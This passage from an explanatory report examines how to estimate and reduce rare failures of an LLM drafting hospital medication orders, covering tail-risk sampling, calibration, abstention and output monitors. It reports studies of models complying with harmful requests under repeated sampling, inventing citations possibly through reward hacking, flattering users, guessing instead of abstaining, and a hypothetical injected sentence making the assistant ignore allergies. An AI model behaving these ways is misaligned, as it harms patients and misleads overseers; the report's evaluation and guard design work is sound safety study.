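where fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The correction works only if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of being in the test. It can also make the estimate jump. Ordinary notes are only about half as common in this test as in use, so a failure on one of them counts almost double. A single such failure would triple the hospital's estimate.

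### Learning where the failures are

The hospital may not know in advance that scanned letters cause trouble. The cross-entropy method finds such patterns from the failures themselves. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers. In one, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and two sevenths of the golf balls are blue. Each problem has about 100,000 versions. The method works as follows:

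1. Give every possible value of every blank the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of versions using these probabilities, run the model on them and mark the answers.
3. Keep the failures, and weight each by P(x) / Q(x) to correct for how the method chose it.
4. For each blank, calculate what share of the weighted failures has each value. If 80% of them have the fraction 2/7, that value gets a new probability of 80%.
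5. Move the old probabilities a tenth of the way towards the new ones, so that a few chance failures don't dominate.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.
7. Mix the result with the original probabilities, for example in a ratio of nine to one. Every version can then still occur, and no failure can count more than ten times.
8. Use the weighted results to estimate the failure rate and its confidence interval.

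The method saves runs only if failures are concentrated, as many were in these experiments. On the juggling problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contained the fraction 2/7. On a problem about coffee, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B involved the number 1 for cups of water, which the model tended to convert needlessly into teaspoons.

In the best case, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. The next-best case gave a factor of 17, and most were below ten. The factor of 156 depends on how Kim and colleagues used the model. They asked it each question 16 times and took the most common answer, which removes random slips and leaves the consistent errors. With four answers per question, the factor in the same case fell to 1.06, almost no improvement over random testing. They also counted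 each set of answers as one run, so both their method and random testing made up to 16 times as many model calls as the run counts suggest.

Their estimates show differences that ordinary benchmarks can't detect. On one problem, all three models answered correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of its versions and Qwen on 0.0614%, 2.4 times as many. On a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, either model would average less than one error.

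A hospital would find the method harder to use because pharmacists have to judge drug orders, whereas a program can mark school maths problems against known answers. The models tested were small, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without voting, which the medication assistant does not use. The method also needs observed failures to update its probabilities. If the assistant errs once in 10,000 drafts, a first batch of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no failure, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

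Free text also has no template with blanks to fill in. The hospital could build notes by combining a ward, a drug, a kidney result and a style of abbreviation, but the measured failure rate would apply only to notes of that kind, which don't cover everything doctors write. The hospital would also need to know how often each combination occurs, whereas Kim and colleagues treated every version of a problem as equally likely.

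### Rare answers to the same prompt

An LLM that samples its tokens at random may also give a dangerous answer to an ordinary note once in thousands of runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, such as asking for help with a fraudulent email. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

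Another model marked these answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make about 63% of requests look dangerous after so many attempts, so the 74% may be too high. Even so, testing only one answer per prompt can miss rare failures.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed by applying importance sampling to the answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

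*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an altered model. The program starts many answers with the original model and regularly shifts effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in failure. When a method of this type continues one unfinished answer in four ways, it counts each continuation as a quarter of that answer, which keeps the estimate correct.

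Both methods use the model's internal activity, so a hospital could apply them to an open-weight model but not to a closed one that returns only text. They estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to deceive the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the hospital would still have to sample many notes to estimate the failure rate in service.

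### Extrapolating from small samples

If testers can't run enough prompts to see a failure, they can measure how likely each prompt was to cause one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that each prompt produces a particular bad output, then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

Suppose the worst of ten prompts causes the bad output with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of prompts by 100 has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will cause the bad output with probability 10⁻². Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest probabilities in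 the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts can help a provider decide where to look for problems before release, but they are too imprecise for the hospital's limit, because a factor of ten is the difference between one harmful draft in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Across their settings, they also underestimated the highest probability in about a third of cases, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

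The experiments are also easier than the hospital's problem because, in most of them, the researchers chose one specific harmful sentence and read its probability directly from the model. A harmful drug order can take many forms, so the hospital would have to run each note hundreds of times and grade the outputs.

### Combining evidence with HIP-LLM

The hospital may have many tests for common drugs but very few for rare ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* proposes a statistical model, HIP-LLM, that combines such results and shows how much the conclusion depends on the assessors' starting assumptions.

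The assessors first divide the system's use into domains and subdomains, which for the medication assistant could be groups of drugs and individual drugs. They count the tests and successes for each drug. HIP-LLM assumes that drugs in the same group have related success rates, so the estimate for a drug with only 40 tests also draws on results from the rest of its group, while the estimate for a drug with 5,000 tests depends mostly on its own results. The assessors then weight each drug's estimated success rate by its share of real orders and add up the results.

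This type of calculation needs a prior, a starting belief about the failure rate before any tests. For a single group of drafts, the simplest version is

estimated failure rate = (failures + a) / (tests + b),

where the prior counts as much as a failures in b earlier tests. An optimist might start from one failure in 10,000 and a pessimist from ten. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the optimist's estimate is one in 40,000 and the pessimist's is one in 4,000. HIP-LLM doesn't choose between them. It repeats the calculation for a whole range of priors and reports the lowest and highest results. In this example, the hospital's limit lies between them, so whether the assistant passes depends on the prior. After 300,000 tests without a failure, the estimates would be one in 310,000 and one in 31,000, and both would pass.

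HIP-LLM also calculates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If the assistant produces harmful drafts at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, it has an 82% chance of getting through a day of 2,000 drafts without a harmful one. Hospital managers may find this probability easier to judge than a failure rate.

The experiments with HIP-LLM show how much the mix of tasks can affect a model's average success rate. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. If the harder test's share of the work rises from 10% to 90%, its average falls from 87% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about equally good at both, so the same change lowers its average only from 89% to 85%.

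These success rates are far below the 99.99% that the hospital needs, as is the true success rate of 58.6% used in the simulated comparison with other methods. In two of that comparison's three scenarios with large samples, HIP-LLM's reported medians lie outside its own 90% interval, which is impossible, so the reported results contain an error. The method is a sensible way to organise evidence, but nobody has shown that it works for very rare failures. It assumes that tasks are independent, with a new chat for each, and that someone supplies the operational profile.

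### When the operational profile is uncertain

The hospital can count last year's orders, but next year's will differ, and the zero-failure rule can allow for some of that change. If no kind of note becomes more than k times as common in service as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k, because no failure's share can grow by more than that. If anticoagulants go from 2% of drafts in the test to 10% in service after the hospital opens an orthopaedic ward, a limit of one in 10,000 becomes one in 2,000. To keep the original limit even if any kind of note doubles its share, the hospital needs 60,000 tests without a failure instead of 30,000.

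The hospital could also test each kind of draft separately, but that would take more tests. With 20 kinds and 30,000 tests without a failure for each, it would need 600,000 tests, or 300 days of output. It could then claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 for any mix of the 20 kinds. The claim might no longer hold if the notes within a kind changed, for instance because doctors started to dictate them.

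The other methods differ in how well they cope with a changing mix:

| Method | Where it uses the profile | If the mix of notes changes |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs, as in Kim and colleagues | In the weights P(x) / Q(x) | Testers can recalculate the weights without new runs, but the estimate may become much less precise |
| Sampling many answers to one prompt, as in Angell and colleagues | Not for a single prompt | The estimate for that prompt still holds, but the overall rate needs a new calculation |
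| Extrapolation, as in Jones and colleagues | In the choice of test prompts | The forecast may be wrong without any warning |
| HIP-LLM | In the weights for each subdomain | Assessors can change the weights, or enter a range of possible values |

HIP-LLM and importance sampling over inputs are the best suited to an uncertain mix of prompts, because both keep the test results separate from the assumptions about use. The hospital could calculate the failure rate for several plausible mixes, such as the one expected in a winter with many respiratory infections, and base its decision on the highest rate. Extrapolation is the least suited because it depends on the rarest and most dangerous prompts in the profile, which testers know least about. Jones and colleagues also did not study changes in the kinds of prompts.

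No method can estimate the failure rate for a kind of note that the test left out. Zhao points out that weighting can correct for having too few tests of some kind, but not for having none. Zhao also excludes deliberate attacks from such estimates. An attacker who finds one sentence that makes the assistant ignore allergies can put it in every note, even if it was rare in the hospital's records.

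## Making the model signal when it may be wrong

Even with a precise failure rate, the pharmacist can't know which of the day's 2,000 drafts is the bad one. If the medication assistant could mark its doubtful drafts, the pharmacist could check those more closely, or a guard could hold them back. An LLM's output and internal activity contain several signals that it may be wrong, but each misses some kinds of error.

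### Calibration and selective answering

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the drafts that a calibrated assistant is 90% confident in, about nine in ten are right.

The pharmacist needs the assistant's confidence to be lower for wrong drafts than for right ones, and calibration alone doesn't ensure this. If 99% of the drafts are right and the assistant reports 99% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the pharmacist still doesn't know which drafts to check.

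If a confidence signal separates correct drafts from incorrect ones, the system can answer selectively, showing drafts whose confidence is above a threshold and abstaining on the rest. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 daily drafts contain an error, and 15 of those are among the 200 drafts with the lowest confidence. Withholding those 200 cuts the error rate in the remaining drafts from 1% to 0.28%. The staff then have to write 200 orders themselves, including 185 that the assistant had drafted correctly.

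Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered correctly in 38.8% of cases, but Llama abstained more often and hallucinated in 30% of cases, compared with 59% for Gemma. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions, which would make an assistant much less useful.

### Why free text has no ready-made probability

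An image classifier, such as the pill-recognition network that Lester and colleagues tested, divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of classes. Its figure for "aspirin 100 mg" is a confidence in that answer, though engineers may need to adjust it to make it calibrated. An LLM divides its probability among texts, and many texts share one meaning. For example:

| Possible text | Probability |
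|---|---|
| amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day | 0.30 |
| 500 mg amoxicillin three times daily | 0.28 |
| amoxicillin 0.5 g three times a day | 0.22 |
| amoxicillin 250 mg three times a day | 0.20 |

The most probable text has a probability of only 30%, but the first three texts give the same order and together have 80%. To calculate that total, a program has to recognise that the three texts mean the same thing, and a long answer has far too many possible wordings to list. Long answers also get lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1.

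*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a mismatch with the answer key doesn't prove a hallucination, because a right answer can be worded in many ways.

Restricting drafts to fixed lists avoids part of this problem, because each order can then be written only one way. But the model may still split its probability between two antibiotics that both suit the patient. Each would then have a low probability even though neither would be an error.

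### Signals of doubt

#### Token probabilities

The model calculates a probability for every token as it generates an answer. A program can average these probabilities over the answer or take the lowest one, on the theory that a very unlikely token marks a weak point. This takes almost no extra computation if the provider discloses the probabilities.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested two ways of detecting wrong maths solutions from a small model, Mistral 7B. One used the lowest token probability, and the other used a second model trained to check each step of a solution. When about 30% of the correct solutions set off false alarms, the second model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions and the lowest token probability caught about half. Flagging solutions at random would have caught 30%.

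#### Stated confidence

A deployer can also ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage, or ask it whether its answer is true and read off the probability of the token "true". This takes one short extra request. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

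Calibration was worse on harder questions. In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*. A model that claims 90% confidence but is right 20% of the time has an error of 70 percentage points. Models have since improved, so the hospital should measure calibration on its own notes.

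#### Agreement among repeated answers

When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it often makes up a different answer each time it is asked. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this confabulation. A program can detect it by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers.

The *Nature* paper tested a simple version on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system abstained. This takes about three requests instead of one. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the paper's scores:

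| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's, but it also removed some right ones. Like any consistency test, it can't detect errors that the model repeats.

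#### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy extends the agreement check to many answers and gives a number instead of a yes or no. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, a program samples several answers and groups them by meaning. A language-inference model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose the assistant drafts an order ten times. Eight drafts say 500 mg in various wordings and two say 250 mg, so H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50. H would be 0 if all ten drafts meant the same thing and 2.3 if each meant something different.

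*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models and found that the method took roughly 20 to 35 times as much computation as asking the model whether its answer was true. Grouping the answers took less than a tenth of that computation, and generating them took nearly all the rest. For the medication assistant, ten drafts per note would mean 20,000 drafts a day.

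A general-purpose inference model might also put "5 mg" and "50 mg" in the same group, because the texts are nearly identical. If the orders have fixed fields, ordinary software can compare the doses more reliably. Neither method would detect a missing anticoagulant if all ten drafts left it out.

#### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as the model processes a question. Researchers have to train it on labelled examples, such as questions marked as answerable or unanswerable. A probe adds very little computation in use, but it needs access to the model's internals, so a hospital can't use one on a closed model.

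*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each answer began, it compared the model's score for its most likely answering token with its score for the most likely abstaining token, such as one that starts "I don't know". Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference between the scores correctly identified which was which 81% of the time on average, but it favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

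They traced this to a small share of each network's components, typically about 5%. Earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse it. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often.

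Such a probe could help when a note lacks a fact that the assistant needs, such as the patient's weight. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect unanswerable questions, not wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that a probe would catch a wrong dose calculated from a complete note.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Each of these signals needs a threshold before it can flag a possible error. Split conformal prediction sets this threshold with a mathematical guarantee, even if the signal is badly calibrated. It is called "split" because it reserves some of the labelled cases only for setting the threshold.

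Suppose the assistant has to choose a dose from a fixed list, and the hospital accepts a 5% error rate. It proceeds as follows:

1. The hospital sets aside 999 past notes that played no part in building or adjusting the system. Pharmacists determine the right dose for each.
2. For each note, a program calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right dose. If that probability was 0.92, the score is 0.08. A high score means that the model did badly.
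3. The program sorts the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
4. It calculates (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 950 and takes the 950th smallest score as the threshold. Say this is 0.70.
5. For a new note, it keeps every dose with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives 0.55 to 500 mg, 0.35 to 250 mg and 0.10 to 1 g, the resulting set contains 500 mg and 250 mg.

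The system can then draft an order when the set contains exactly one dose and abstain otherwise.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right dose at least 95% of the time, on average over random draws of the 999 notes and the new one. This is because the new note's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, and the lowest 950 ranks fall within the threshold. This reasoning works only if the new note comes from the same distribution as the other 999, so a change in patients or in how doctors write would break it.

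### What the guarantee leaves out

The average can hide a group of patients for whom the method always fails. If 5% of the patients are on dialysis, the set could omit the right dose for all of them and contain it for everyone else, and the guarantee would still hold. The hospital can calibrate separately for dialysis patients, but only if it has thought of the group and has enough of their notes.

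The 95% also applies to all the sets taken together, so the drafts that the system shows can be wrong more than 5% of the time. If half of the sets contain several doses and always include the right one, one in ten of the single-dose sets can be wrong.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular hospital may be unlucky with its 999 notes. For 95% of such sets, the true rate will lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%. Schirmer and colleagues describe a stricter version that holds for all but a chosen fraction of the sets. It requires a more cautious threshold and usually more calibration cases.

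A 5% error rate would mean 100 wrong sets a day, far above the risk budget. For a rate of one in 10,000, the hospital would need at least 9,999 calibration notes, and the threshold would then be the worst score among them. The sets would probably be too large to be useful.

The hospital could instead use the method to set an alarm that catches 95% of harmful drafts. It would then have to calibrate the alarm on at least 19 harmful drafts, because the rule requires (missed drafts + 1) / (all harmful drafts + 1) to be at most 5%. If one draft in 10,000 is harmful, finding 19 means pharmacists have to mark about 190,000 drafts, or 95 days of output. Even then, there is a one-in-20 chance that the alarm catches fewer than 85% of harmful drafts. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 95%, the hospital needs 59 harmful drafts, which would take almost ten months to collect.

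The alarm would meet its target even with a poor signal, but it would go off constantly. With a random signal, it would have to flag about 95% of all drafts. Schirmer and colleagues found that a checker trained for the specific task caught nearly all harmful outputs, while a general-purpose one caught fewer than 80% on another dataset. *AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that complete systems with built-in uncertainty estimates remain rare in aviation.

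### Removing doubtful claims from text

A summary of a patient's history has no fixed list of possible answers, so researchers adapt the method by deleting parts of the text. A program divides the summary into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, such as the share of repeated summaries of the same history that contain it. For each of the 999 calibration summaries, pharmacists mark the wrong claims, and the program records the highest confidence score of any wrong claim, or zero if there is none. The threshold is the 950th smallest of these numbers. The system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold, and at least 95% of the shortened summaries will contain no wrong claim, under the same conditions as before.

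The method also deletes true claims. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a summary makes these claims:

| Claim | Confidence score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has atrial fibrillation | 1.0 | Kept |
| The patient takes warfarin | 0.9 | Kept |
| Kidney function is normal | 0.7 | Deleted |
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | 0.6 | Deleted |

If the allergy is real, the shortened summary is more dangerous than the original, although everything left in it is true. Even an empty summary would satisfy the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto, who proposed the approach in 2024, reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. That may be enough for an encyclopedia article, but the NOHARM benchmark showed that omissions can be the main source of severe harm in medical advice. The method also doesn't help with the order itself, because an order without a dose is useless.

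### Why models guess

All of these methods are meant to detect doubt that the model could, in principle, express in words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often don't express doubt because developers train and score them in ways that reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues first consider the initial training on large amounts of text. Writing a valid answer is at least as hard as judging whether an answer is valid, because a model that reliably gives valid answers higher probabilities could also serve as the judge. They prove that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in judging, apart from some usually small corrections. A model cannot judge facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, unless it has seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of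 birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right then beats abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs L points, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L,

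which is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9, it should be more than 90% sure.

The *Nature* paper illustrates the problem with two small OpenAI models, tested on the same factual questions as before. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5 mini 16.0%, so o4-mini would rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with only 20.8% for GPT-5 mini, which declined to answer most of the questions. When instructed to answer every question, the two models were almost equally accurate.

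Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a penalty in each question. The *Nature* paper tested this with the four larger models. Under plain accuracy scoring, the agreement check lowered every model's score, which would discourage a developer from using it. With the scoring rule in the question, the check raised every score. But without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

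#### Is the scoring really to blame?

Some evidence links later training to made-up answers. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open-weight models before and after this training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The share of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but these figures may be too high because the automatic judge sometimes failed to find real works. Asking for citations sharply increased inventions in the models that had received this training, but not in most of those that hadn't.

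Before running the tests, Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be largest where invention was most tempting, but it wasn't. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they couldn't supply. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones. Training on their preferences could therefore encourage guessing even if every benchmark changed its scoring. The *Nature* paper also acknowledges that real users rarely state how serious an error would be.

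Xu and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in 2024, when they proved that no LLM can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible if an abstention doesn't count as a hallucination. Neither position helps much with misreadings, where the right answer is in the patient's note and the model has no apparent reason to abstain.

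### Do newer models abstain better?

Newer models do better on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test. In its 2026 standings, the top score rose from 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 44 (GPT-6 Astra) and is now 67 (Claude Fable 5.2).

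Much of this progress is in knowledge rather than abstention. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the index, which makes it possible to separate the two:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Abstention has improved too, but on the questions it didn't get right, the best model still gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. The test's penalty of 1 for a wrong answer rewards any guess that is more than 50% likely to be right, which is far too lenient for drug orders.

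Invented references seem to have become rare in the newest models. Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that Stanford researchers found almost none, although the models had become more likely to flatter users. Naboulsi's much higher figures come from open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so a hospital that runs a smaller model on its own computers may not benefit from this progress.

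Progress has not been steady. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average, across 20 datasets. That average comes from only two pairs of models.

A deployer can't change how the provider trained the model, but it can state the stakes in the instructions it gives the model. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach for models whose internals can't be accessed. The hospital could tell the assistant that a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, which means it should draft an order only when it is more than 99% sure. To test this, the hospital could delete the patient's weight from 500 test notes and count how often the assistant still drafts a weight-based dose.

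## Monitoring and blocking unsafe outputs during operation

A guard is software that checks a model's outputs and withholds unsafe ones. For example, if an LLM assistant drafts a weight-based dose for a patient with no recorded weight, ordinary software can detect the missing weight and withhold the draft, whether or not the assistant indicated uncertainty. Established guards are simple enough to verify thoroughly, but they can enforce only rules that someone can write down, so researchers are also developing guards that learn from examples, including some that are LLMs themselves.

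### Keeping a reactor inside its safe region

The designers of a guard first define a safe region, a set of conditions under which the harm they want to prevent can't happen. The guard monitors the few quantities that define the region's boundary. When one of them gets too close to its limit, the guard overrides the normal controls and puts the system into a safe fallback state.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to monitor a nuclear plant, without tracking every detail inside the core. They compare this to judging an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate.

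Suppose the pressure must stay below 170 bar. It can rise by up to 2 bar per second, a shutdown takes three seconds to work, and the sensors may be wrong by 1 bar. The guard then has to start the shutdown at

170 − (2 × 3) − 1 = 163 bar.

This limit suits a guard very well because instruments measure pressure directly, engineers can use physics to calculate how fast it can rise, and stopping the chain reaction while continuing to cool the core is a known, good fallback. The guard works the same way whatever runs the normal controls, so its verification would still hold if an LLM ran them.

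Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard where a right answer is hard to construct but easier to check. A guard can make the system safer and give assessors more confidence that the system is safe. The alternative is to build a second system for the same job and compare the results. That probably improves safety too, but it is very hard to show by how much, because the two systems may fail on the same cases.

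### Medication rules that a guard can enforce

For drug orders, a set of rules defines the safe region. The guard should take the patient's weight and allergies from the hospital's records rather than from the assistant's text. Otherwise, a draft order based on a wrong weight could pass because the check uses the same wrong weight.

| Rule | What the guard reads | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
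| Each dose is below the ceiling for the patient's weight and kidney function | Drug list, weight, laboratory result | Yes, if the records are right |
| All current orders together are below the daily ceiling | Ingredients of every drug, current orders | Yes |
| No drug belongs to a class on the allergy list | Allergy list, drug classes | Yes, but it misses an allergy that appears only in a note |
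| No needed drug is missing | Diagnoses and operations | Only for needs that someone has written down, such as an anticoagulant after a hip replacement |
| The drug suits the patient's condition | The whole history | No |

The second rule is necessary because two orders that are safe separately can be dangerous together. One order might give a patient 4 g of paracetamol a day, the usual adult maximum, as plain tablets, and another might add 4 g in a combined painkiller. A guard that checked each order separately would pass both.

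A ceiling also lets many wrong doses through. If the right dose is 250 mg and the ceiling is 1 g, the guard blocks a tenfold overdose but passes a fourfold one.

When a draft breaks a rule, the guard can withhold it, show the pharmacist which rule it broke and leave them to write the order. This fallback is less safe than shutting down a reactor, because the patient may need the drug soon. A mistakenly recorded allergy, for example, could delay an antibiotic for someone with sepsis. The hospital therefore has to include the guard in its hazard analysis and set a deadline for dealing with withheld drafts. If the allergy list fails to load, the guard has to withhold the draft and report the fault.

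### Guards for errors that break no simple rule

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes several layers of guards around an LLM. One searches the output for forbidden words or patterns, another enforces safety rules, including rules about the order of events, and a third tries to predict problems. The paper presents this design as a vision and doesn't test it. Usefully, the system discards any unreliable prediction from a learned component and falls back on the formal rules. In the hospital, this would let a learned guard add alarms but never cancel one raised by the dose rules.

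The main options differ in what they compare:

| Guard | What it compares | What it might catch | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-input detector | A new note with the notes in the hospital's tests | A letter in Portuguese, or a child's record | An error on an ordinary note |
| Rule-based check | The draft with fixed limits and records | A dose above the ceiling | A wrong dose below the ceiling |
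| Classifier or LLM guard | The draft with learned patterns or written instructions | A drug that doesn't fit the diagnosis | An error that it shares with the assistant |
| Sequential monitor | A running score with a calibrated threshold | A summary that goes wrong halfway through | Anything the score doesn't reflect |

To build an unfamiliar-input detector, the hospital could turn each of its test notes into an embedding (a list of numbers). A program measures the distance from each note to its nearest neighbour and sets a threshold that 99% of the notes don't exceed. It then flags any new note whose distance to the nearest test note is above the threshold. This is useful because the measured failure rate applies only to notes like those in the test. But an unfamiliar note isn't necessarily difficult, so the detector might repeatedly flag notes written on a new form and miss a familiar-looking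 note with one misleading sentence.

Rule-based checks are fast, and some have done well in experiments. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated robots, adding milliseconds of overhead per rule. These checks cover one action or a short series, so they can't detect when a permitted action is the first step of a harmful plan.

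Classifier guards such as Llama Guard, which judges whether a conversation is harmful, learn from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. An LLM guard can instead follow written instructions, such as a hospital's prescribing policy. Dantas and colleagues report that LlamaFirewall, a combination of guards that Meta runs, cut the success rate of attacks in one benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. These attacks were deliberate, so the result gives little idea of how well a guard would spot an accidental mistake in a drug order.

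### A sequential monitor step by step

Many guards check an output repeatedly while the model generates it, and each check can raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of steps in correct outputs and its errors are independent, about 40% of correct 50-step outputs will trigger at least one false alarm. Sequential monitors limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole output.

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues tested a simple monitor of this type. Suppose the medication assistant writes a summary of the patient's history before it drafts an order, and the hospital accepts false alarms on 5% of correct summaries. The method would work as follows:

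1. The hospital chooses a verifier, a separate model that reads the text so far after each sentence and estimates the probability that it is correct.
2. Pharmacists collect 999 correct summaries from the same kind of notes that the assistant will receive in use.
3. The verifier scores these summaries sentence by sentence, and a program records the lowest score in each summary.
4. The program sorts the 999 lowest scores from smallest to largest. It calculates (999 + 1) × 0.05 = 50 and takes the 50th smallest as the threshold. Say this is 0.35.
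5. In operation, the verifier scores each new summary in the same way. If the scores are 0.97, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.28, the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth sentence, the first to score below 0.35.
6. The system stops the assistant and passes the case to a stronger verifier or a person.

The threshold comes from the lowest score in each summary, so the 5% limit applies to the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a summary. Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, this limit is an average over possible calibration sets and holds only if the calibration summaries match those in use. Because the limit applies to each summary separately, a hospital that produces 2,000 summaries a day could still get about 100 false alarms a day.

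Schirmer and colleagues compared this design with the e-valuator, a more complex monitor that accumulates evidence from step to step. Suppose low scores occur at 30% of steps in wrong answers and 10% of steps in right ones. Each low score multiplies the evidence of an error by 3, and any other score multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. The evidence starts at 1, so three low scores in a row bring it to 27. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20, a correct answer has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever setting it off, however long the answer is. This guarantee holds only if the percentages are accurate, and developers have to estimate them.

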